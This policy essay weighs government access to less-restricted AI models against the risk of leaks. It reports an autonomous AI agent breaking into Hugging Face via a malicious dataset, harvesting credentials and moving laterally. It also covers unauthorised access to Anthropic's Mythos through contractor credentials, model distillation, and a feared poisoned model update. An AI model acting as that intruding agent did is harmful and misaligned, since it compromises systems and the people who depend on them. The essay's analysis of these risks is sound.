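| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | 14–25% |
| Lyptus Research | Offensive hacking | 5.7 months | 17% |
| Raschka | General ability | 93 days | 32% |

The Lyptus study also gives a rough estimate of how much models' hacking ability improves in a given time. It measured the hacking tasks that models can complete by how long a human would need for them, and found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The best open-weight models lag the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long. At that rate, thirty days of progress lengthens the tasks by about 13%, for example from three hours to just under three and a half.

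### What the estimate leaves out

Epoch counted back from October to get its figure of six to seven months, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, four or five months after the closed models it resembled. Depending on when Z.ai published the weights, a gang may have waited less than six months for a model of that standard.

It also averages very different skills. In results that eWeek reported, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. But it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% on a test of writing code to exploit them, and completed 130 attack tasks to Mythos 5's 247 in a six-hour trial. A government that relied on refusals would have had a considerable lead in exploiting flaws but none in finding them.

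Progress is also uneven. Mythos Preview appeared in April and scored 165 on Epoch's index. GLM-5.3 was still five points behind it in October, so an agency that got Mythos Preview when it appeared still had an advantage six months later. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Mantell and Stewart add that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

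These studies cover only released models. If a rival state has a strong unreleased model, refusals in America's public models give the US government no advantage over that state. Those refusals mainly restrict groups that depend on models built by others, such as criminals and weaker governments.

Criminals can also do damage with a model that is months behind the frontier. Software projects often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks this way on six releases of the web browser Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. A defender who finds flaws with a better model therefore has to get the fixes onto users' machines quickly,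 or the fixes will help attackers.

A successful repair, however, outlasts the lead, so how an agency uses its time matters as much as how much time it has. If the government uses its extra month to fix the software in a power station, the station is still safer after the gang catches up in July. If it uses the month to steal a secret from a foreign ministry, it still has the secret afterwards.

There is little basis for estimating the size of the advantage outside cybersecurity, and AISI warned against extending its findings to other abilities. For some tasks the advantage is probably already zero. For example, if Claude refuses to help a citizen trace a neighbour's associates, the citizen can use an older open-weight model.

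### Who got which models in 2026

Anthropic limited the first Mythos model to selected partners in April because criminals could have used it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The Decoder reported that the company estimated comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months. GLM-5.3's position in October suggests that six months was closer for cybersecurity.

The White House meanwhile prepared rules for giving the government an early look at such models. According to PPC Land, a draft published by Politico on 22 May allowed 90 days for this. Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI. The final order cut the period to 30 days. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbyist Sean Cooksey called this "a minor win for the tech industry" but said there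 were still fears that a voluntary system could become mandatory.

Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using secret tests of hacking ability. A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to select those partners. The government's access comes with conditions to protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The order does not mention what models refuse to do, so a developer could take part by supplying the same version the public will get.

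The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and released it to the public on 13 October. If Google had given it to the government the full 30 days before the partners, on 31 August, officials would have had it 43 days before the public.

The order rules out a mandatory licence. But Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in a post that developers cannot see or contest the test that decides whether a model is covered, and can only decline to hand the model over (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026).

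Participation soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, treats the outcome as licensing in practice.

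The export dispute also interrupted the government's own work, since parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Trump's memorandum warns agencies against relying on companies that could cut them off, but this interruption began with another government department.

Ordinary federal offices got no head start with GPT-5.6 either. OpenAI released it to the public in July, and it reached the company's approved service for federal customers in August. The pressing problem for those offices was slow procurement.

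That month the White House told developers that its testing programme would exclude open-weight models. On the same day the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The programme therefore leaves out models that, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release.

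By December, the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been gone for five months, but Anthropic had kept separate public and vetted versions for later releases. Open-weight models had not fallen further behind in general ability. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* records estimates of their average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure of 93 days is close to the earlier estimate.

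### The break-in at Hugging Face

A state advantage can weaken everyone else who defends computers, including companies, allied governments and organisations too small to have a security team. Hugging Face described such a problem in *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026. An AI agent working without human direction had used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's servers. It collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

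The intruder's activity log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI models to reconstruct what had happened, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The requests contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. The commercial providers' safeguards blocked these requests because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Using GLM-5.2, the team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

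According to Open Source For You (2026), the models that refused were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. This is uncertain because Hugging Face did not name the models, and both Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describe them as unnamed.

The case is good evidence that refusals can delay a defender in an emergency, but a model reserved for the government would not have helped Hugging Face, a private company. Even a hosted model without refusals would have met only part of the company's needs, because it also valued keeping the attacker's data and its own credentials on its own machines.

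Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but Sacks thought it was. In a post that SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted, he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks "that Chinese models handle without issue". He is right that a refusal protects little once a free model will do the same job, though it may still slow down people who lack the skill or equipment to run that model. His argument doesn't apply to tasks at which open-weight models are clearly worse, such as writing the exploits on which GLM-5.3 fell behind Mythos 5. It also doesn't justify giving the state a less restricted model than the public, since it is an argument for loosening restrictions for everyone.

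### Allies and small organisations

In his June order, Trump told officials to help state and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He told them to do the same for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order doesn't extend this help to allied governments. In the memorandum, Trump asked the Secretary of State to develop a plan for sharing American findings about foreign AI threats with allies. Those findings can't replace a model that can look for flaws in an ally's own networks.

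American decisions about access also harm allies. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic shut them off worldwide. A Danish hospital using Fable 5 to check its software would have lost access to the model. Britain is better placed than most allies because AISI tests some American models before release, but its testers' access does not extend to British hospitals.

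Attackers are already using open models. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Taiwan can defend itself with open-weight models, but not with a frontier model that the US government keeps for itself.

The effect of an American head start on such allies depends on what US agencies do with the flaws they find. If they report a flaw in widely used software and the maker repairs it, Taiwan gets the repair too. If they keep the flaw secret so they can use it for spying, Taiwan stays exposed to anyone else who finds it. Trump's order supports reporting by setting up a clearinghouse where government and industry can check flaws and distribute repairs, but it does not require the NSA to submit every flaw it discovers.

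The advantage may be short-lived in either case. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) read this as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI's offensive abilities from adversaries. If so, an ally gains more from good defences than from early access, though early access would give it more time to build those defences.

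### Including private defenders

Providers can answer much of the objection by giving less restricted models to private defenders whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme after the break-in, according to Open Source For You. The programme gives vetted security teams more capability and fewer restrictions. Anthropic offers its Mythos models on a similar basis, and Z.ai similarly restricted GLM-5.3 to security partners early on.

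Vetting deals with the problem that Hugging Face described. A filter cannot determine from a file of attack commands alone whether the attacker or the victim sent it. A provider that has already checked who controls the account can let the victim's request through without changing what the public version refuses.

But Hugging Face got this access only after it had needed it. It advised others to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". A rural hospital that applies on the morning of an attack could lose its records while it waits for approval, and it may have no staff who know how to use the model. A security contractor could get approval in advance and serve many hospitals. Foreign hospitals would need the same arrangement, and American export rules would have to permit it.

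Under Trump's order, officials can help developers choose who gets early access to a covered model. Officials may know which power companies are most exposed, but they could also favour large contractors they already deal with. Published criteria and a deadline for answering applications would make it easier for a small company to challenge a refusal.

If private defenders get the head start too, it no longer justifies a special version for the state, since military and private defenders can use the same vetted model. The state could then claim special treatment only for tasks that no one else may lawfully do, such as breaking into a foreign government's computers. For those, an agency could ask for permission and a model that doesn't refuse the specific work, rather than one that refuses as little as possible.

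## The risk that a less restricted model leaks

Each agency, contractor or hospital that gets a less restricted model is another place it can leak from. Some leaks can be undone more fully than others.

### Four kinds of leak

A leak through stolen credentials is the easiest kind to undo. Someone who steals an official's password can use the model as that official could until the provider or the agency closes the account. With hosted access, closing it takes minutes once somebody notices the theft, though the thief keeps any answers already received.

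An insider or contractor with permission to use the model can leak its outputs. The employer can dismiss that person but cannot get the outputs back. If an analyst sells a description of a flaw in a web server, the server's maker can still repair the flaw, but there is no such remedy for a leaked pathogen design.

An outsider can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers to a great many questions and training another model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The copy is usually less capable than the original because it learns only what the answers contain. The provider can block the accounts that collect the answers, but cannot withdraw a copy that someone has already trained. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with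 Claude.

Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. The thief has the whole model, needs no account, and can copy it for others.

Loosening a model's restrictions makes a stolen password much more dangerous but makes little difference if the weights are stolen. A thief who logs in to a government variant of Claude with an official's password meets fewer refusals and filters than one who logs in to the public version. But someone who steals the public version's weights can run the model without the filters and train away the refusals. The danger of weight theft therefore depends mostly on how many copies exist and who guards them. Installing the public model on 50 agency networks would carry almost the same risk from weight theft as installing a government variant there.

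### Classified networks

A classified network has no ordinary connection to the public internet, so a criminal abroad cannot guess passwords remotely. Its users have security clearances and often work in guarded buildings. These barriers make it much harder for outsiders to steal access or collect outputs in bulk.

Giving a government a less restricted model can put a copy where the provider cannot see it. If a Department of War employee copied Claude's weights from the department's systems, Anthropic would learn of it only if the department noticed and told the company. OpenAI's arrangement, as the company describes it, avoids some of this problem because OpenAI keeps running its own safeguards.

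Agencies do not always notice when their secrets are stolen. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools from an isolated internal network. An internal CIA review found that the agency did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing the material about a year later. If Schulte had given the tools to a foreign government that kept quiet, the CIA might never have known.

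### The Athens wiretaps

Phone companies have equipment for carrying out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2004 somebody in Athens turned this equipment on the Greek government.

*The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the method from parliamentary testimony and technical records. The Swedish company Ericsson made the switches that connected calls on Vodafone's Greek network. One part of Ericsson's wiretapping software copied a suspect's calls to a police line, and the other let operators enter each authorised wiretap and kept a record of it. An upgrade in early 2003 gave Vodafone the part that copied calls, but Vodafone had not bought the part that kept records. An auditor therefore had no list of authorised wiretaps to compare with the active ones.

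In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, the intruders altered 29 blocks of code in the switches. The switches then sent a copy of every call on about 100 phones to prepaid mobiles. The prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers and the mayor of Athens were among the targets. The added code hid itself from the list of running programs, and an intruder could turn off the switch's activity log by typing six spaces after a harmless command.

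The wiretaps lasted about seven months. They were discovered only because the intruders updated their code in January 2005 and accidentally blocked some text messages. Ericsson investigated the failed messages and found the code, and Vodafone removed it on 8 March. No recordings have surfaced, so the damage to Greek state secrets is unknown. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. During the investigation, the company had wiped access logs in an upgrade and destroyed the visitor books for one of its sites.

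The culprits may once have had permission to wiretap. A former US intelligence official told The Intercept (*A Death in Athens*, 2015) that the NSA had installed wiretaps for the Olympics with the Greek government's approval, promised to remove them, and then secretly turned them back on. Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official in February 2015, but the US government has not confirmed any involvement. It is also unclear whether Vodafone insiders helped the intruders. In 2006 the regulator called their participation "absolutely necessary" at some stages, according to Neos Kosmos, a Greek-Australian newspaper. Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of an inside job and thought the intruders could have worked remotely.

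The closest AI equivalent to the Vodafone case is stolen credentials, because the intruders used a capability that was already in the network and lost it when Vodafone deleted their code. The case is a reason to keep a government model's usage logs on a separate system that the model's users and administrators cannot alter, and to have somebody check the logs against each user's permissions.

### The altered constant in Juniper's firewalls

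In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls. Companies used these devices to run virtual private networks, which encrypt traffic between sites such as a branch office and headquarters. The code let someone decrypt that traffic.

The weakness was in Dual EC, the random number generator in which the NSA had put a back door. The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two fixed public values, P and Q, which are points on a curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. In each round the generator does two things:

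- it computes sQ and releases most of the result as random output;
- it computes sP and takes its next secret number from the result.

Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then sP = d(sQ), so they can multiply the output by d to get the generator's next secret number. The output leaves out 16 bits, so they have to try 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. After that, they can predict everything the generator will produce, including encryption keys.

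Juniper had added Dual EC to its software in 2008 with its own value of Q. The company said that a second generator scrambled the output before anyone could see it. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) found that a programming error made the software skip this step. In 2012 somebody got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different value. Juniper then distributed the altered software for more than three years. Checkoway and colleagues put their own Q into a device they had bought and decrypted its traffic, which confirmed that the attack worked.

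Customers could not have detected the change by testing the generator, because its output looks equally random with either value of Q. The exposed customers included telecommunications companies and US military agencies, according to The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021). The amount of traffic the intruders decrypted is not public.

The Pentagon may have helped to create the weakness. According to a Bloomberg article reposted on the data-breach mailing list BreachExchange, former employees said the Pentagon tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC, and Juniper added Dual EC to please a large customer despite some engineers' concerns. The article attributes the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. In a 2020 letter reported by CyberScoop, Juniper publicly blamed only a "sophisticated nation-state hacking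 unit".

If an AI service exempts government accounts from its filters, an intruder could do something similar by adding an account to the list of exemptions. This would be like stealing an official's credentials, except that changing the password would not stop it. The provider could quickly reverse the change once it found it, but Juniper took three years to find a change to a single constant and its matching test value.

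### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It could take over a vulnerable computer across a network without the user clicking on anything, so an attacker could build it into a program that spread by itself.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool, and how they got it remains unknown. When the NSA learned of the theft, it told Microsoft about the flaw the tool exploited, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by Malware News.

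Attackers used the tool on 12 May in WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on England's National Health Service (NHS). WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and forced five areas to divert emergency patients. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494. The attack would have been worse if a security researcher had not found and triggered a kill switch that evening.

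NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also used EternalBlue, along with other methods, and destroyed data on the computers it infected. Fortune (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of machines at a cost of up to $300 million. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion, according to a Wired article quoted in Xanni (2018). The US and British governments blamed Russia, which denied it.

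The NSA's loss of the tool was only one cause of this damage. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, and the NHS's technology agency had sent critical alerts in March and April. Every infected NHS organisation was running Windows systems that it had not patched or that Microsoft no longer supported.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak of EternalBlue to thieves taking Tomahawk missiles from the US military (Fortune, 2017). Unlike a missile, which can go off only once, EternalBlue could be copied by anybody. Stolen model weights can also be copied, and the owner cannot recall the copies in either case. Weights would be harder to deal with, because Microsoft could stop EternalBlue with a single repair. No such repair exists for a stolen model, since people could keep using it to look for new flaws after defenders had fixed the earlier ones.

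### Salt Typhoon

A 1994 law requires American phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies and might have reached the systems that handle wiretap requests.

The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed much of this in November. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine affected phone companies. In August 2025 the FBI said that the wider campaign had reached at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. In an advisory that month, the United States and its allies dated related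 activity to at least 2021 and said the hackers had relied heavily on known flaws in network equipment.

Salt Typhoon is most like a leak of outputs. The phone companies could expel the hackers and repair their routers, but they could not get the call records back. A government AI system's stored prompts would be similarly sensitive, because they would show which people an agency was investigating and what it did not yet know about them. A spy might want those prompts more than the model. The logs that inspectors use to catch abuse therefore need protection too.

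After the intrusions, CISA advised people at high risk of surveillance to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, which phone companies cannot read.

### More holders, more chances to leak

Suppose that each organisation holding a copy of a model has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and that these chances are independent. One holder avoids a leak with probability 0.99, and n holders all avoid one with probability 0.99^n, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^n. The table also shows this probability if security is ten times better.

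| Holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year, at 1% each | At 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

If 50 holders each have a 0.1% chance of a leak, the total risk is about the same as with five holders at 1% each. An agency that wants to share a model with ten times as many holders would have to cut each holder's chance of a leak to a tenth to keep the total risk the same.

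The 1% is invented, and the four cases above aren't enough to estimate a real figure, because nobody knows how many similar systems have never leaked or have leaked undetected. The calculation also applies only to organisations that hold the weights. If 200 offices log in to one hosted model, each has its own passwords to protect, but the weights stay with the host.

The risks to different copies are probably not independent either. Many holders would use the same software and contractors, so one flaw could expose them all, as the altered constant did to Juniper's customers. This overlap can make at least one leak less likely than the table suggests. If a single contractor ran all 50 copies and the only danger was a 1% yearly chance of a break-in there, the yearly chance of a leak would be 1%, but a break-in would expose every copy.

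Attackers also choose their targets. A spy service needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the holder with the worst security, so one careless agency can matter more than 49 careful ones. If the spies fail there, they can try the next weakest. The average security across agencies is therefore a poor measure of this risk.

The provider already holds the model, so a first government copy raises the number of holders from one to two. Under the table's assumptions, this adds about one percentage point to the yearly risk of a leak. That increase is modest, so leak risk is a much weaker argument against a single well-guarded government copy than against 200 copies.

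### Leaks of AI models so far

Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had used it regularly since that day. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials to get in, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They used information from an earlier leak to work out where to find the model, and they still had access when the story broke, Fortune (2026) reported.

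The group reportedly did not use Mythos for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of access through a supplier's systems and had no sign that its own systems were affected. That wording suggests the company may have learned of the intrusion from journalists. US agencies were starting to use Mythos around then, but there is no evidence that the group entered through a government system. The weak point was a private contractor, which is a problem for any plan to share such models with vetted companies.

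Other people buy access. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model, and a reseller sells the use of accounts that it has opened or stolen. The NCSC did not say that anyone was selling government access, but because resellers are already in business, someone who stole an official's login might easily find a buyer.

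Many of the tools were made for defenders, who use them to test their own networks, but the NCSC found attackers using them on other people's networks. Attackers reportedly used the best known tool, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The clearest known leaks of model weights are older and involved weaker models. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders it trusted.

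Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies protect their weights today. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, described five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND's researchers thought reaching the highest level would take years and need help from national security agencies. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, but did not claim they would stop a determined state.

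One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. With a limit of 10 megabits a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days instead of minutes, which gives the company time to notice. The limit protects only the computers that have it, so a copy on a government network needs its own. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

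### When open-weight models catch up

A leak might matter little if anyone can download an equally good model a few months later. The NCSC's findings partly support this argument. The agency said that the tools attackers were using gave them "no new capability", only more speed and persistence at a lower cost, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In 2017 the NHS was likewise vulnerable to a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Criminals who can do this much damage with known flaws and free models may gain little from a stolen frontier model.

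Because open-weight models catch up, the period in which a leak is dangerous is also shorter. If a model stays ahead of them for six months, the earlier assumptions give a 22% chance of a leak in that time with 50 holders and 63% with 200. Over a full year, the chances are 39% and 87%.

But a few months can be long enough to do serious harm. The NotPetya attack used EternalBlue less than 11 weeks after the Shadow Brokers published it. People with a stolen model could use it to find many flaws in that time and then steal secrets or destroy data, and a later open-weight release would not undo that harm.

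The lead may also be worth more just after a jump in capability. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find their own way in. A thief who stole such a model at that point would gain more than one who stole an ordinary update. A rival company could also use stolen weights to improve its own models, which would shorten the lead that was supposed to limit the damage.

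Supporters of government variants weaken their own case if they argue that free models make a leak harmless. If free models are that good, an agency can run one on its own computers and train away the refusals, so it has less need of a special version from Anthropic or OpenAI. If the special version is much better than any free model, it is more useful both to the agency and to anyone who steals it.

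## Whether "any lawful use" is limit enough

An "any lawful use" clause bars a provider from forbidding a government customer any use the law permits, even uses it forbids to everyone else. In February 2026 Anthropic refused such a clause from the Department of War. The government then banned Anthropic's products, and two federal courts have since reached different results on whether the government could do so.

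### The case for the clause

Supporters of the clause argue that elected officials should decide how the country uses force and intelligence, because voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to pay for a war, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington made a related point in a September ruling against Anthropic, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026). Katsas accepted that a model with too many constraints could fail in an operation and that one with too few could pick the wrong targets. In his view, the president and the secretary of war should weigh those dangers.

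The law already limits officials. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs intelligence wiretaps inside the United States, and the laws of war apply to every weapon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, objected that its terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". If Congress has considered and allowed a practice, a supplier that bans it overrides Congress for every agency that depends on its product.

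Somebody also has to interpret a ban. Suppose an officer wants Claude to search the messages of 300 Americans who live near a military base. It isn't obvious whether this is "mass surveillance", and if the officer has to ask Anthropic, the company takes part in the decision. Michael told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic's leaders had proposed a similar arrangement in December 2025, under which the department would have had to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its bans.

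Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The executive had made a comment to a software supplier, and Anthropic took no further action. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Even so, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on.

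This uncertainty is a better argument than the claim that Anthropic held a veto. Anthropic could not see or stop what the department did with Claude, so it could only complain afterwards that the contract had been broken. OpenAI, by its own account, controls the safeguards that run alongside its model on classified networks. The department therefore allowed OpenAI a more practical veto than the contractual one it refused Anthropic.

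### The case against it

Surveillance law mostly governs how officials may obtain information. The work of reading that information long limited surveillance too, but AI removes much of that work. Anthropic told the department that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. A supporter of the clause can reply that Congress should update the law, which would bind every agency and every supplier. That is a good reason to want legislation, but companies still have to decide what to sell while Congress is deciding.

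A model can also perform a lawful task badly. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. The department has some relevant expertise too, since it tests each model before using it and knows its own operations better than Anthropic does. Anthropic could have warned the department in writing and left the decision to commanders, but it wanted a ban because a mistake in lethal autonomous warfare could be so grave.

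The reliability argument supports the ban on autonomous warfare only while Claude is unreliable. If tests showed that a later model identified targets dependably, Anthropic would need another reason to keep the ban. Its ban on mass surveillance doesn't have this weakness, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance easier.

Finally, a company may decline to sell to the government, as Thayer agrees. The California court found it undisputed that the department may choose its own AI suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. Either side could therefore have ended the relationship. The dispute is about what the government may do to a company that refuses, beyond buying elsewhere.

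The right to decline is easier to defend when the buyer has alternatives. Claude had no competitor on the department's classified systems until February 2026, but by May the department had several other suppliers. If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two bans, a few executives would have decided what the military could do with the best models.

### From the memorandum to the designations

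The negotiations began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction. Anthropic would not give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth issued the order making the clause compulsory on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

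Amodei and Michael exchanged draft contract language by email throughout the winter. Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, while news reports quoted Hegseth as refusing to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors.

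Hegseth's other threat was to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders for national defence. The department could then have tried to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the bans. The California court thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. A department can need a product and distrust its maker, so the threats aren't strictly incompatible, but it would be odd to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the army. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so neither court had to decide whether it lets the government force a company to drop such bans.

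Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

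Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors' other business. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they also said the formal designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for civilian customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

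Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, whose memorandum had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. OpenAI, which had just made its own agreement with the department, said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

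### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under the newer law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

The older law, section 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may do these things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or manipulate how it works.

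#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on the case on 27 August. The California court read section 3252 as applying to covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. A supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael finished after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. After Anthropic explained that it could not access models already in service, the government argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

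Lin also found that officials had skipped required steps. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order went beyond the president's constitutional powers, and her ruling leaves the government free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

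#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already refused on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the label therefore still blocked contractors from using Claude on defence contracts.

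Before the hearing in May, the court asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivering them. The law firm Jones Walker thought the case for the exclusion would collapse if the judges read the evidence as Lin had. But at the hearing, Katsas worried that the model might still be unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

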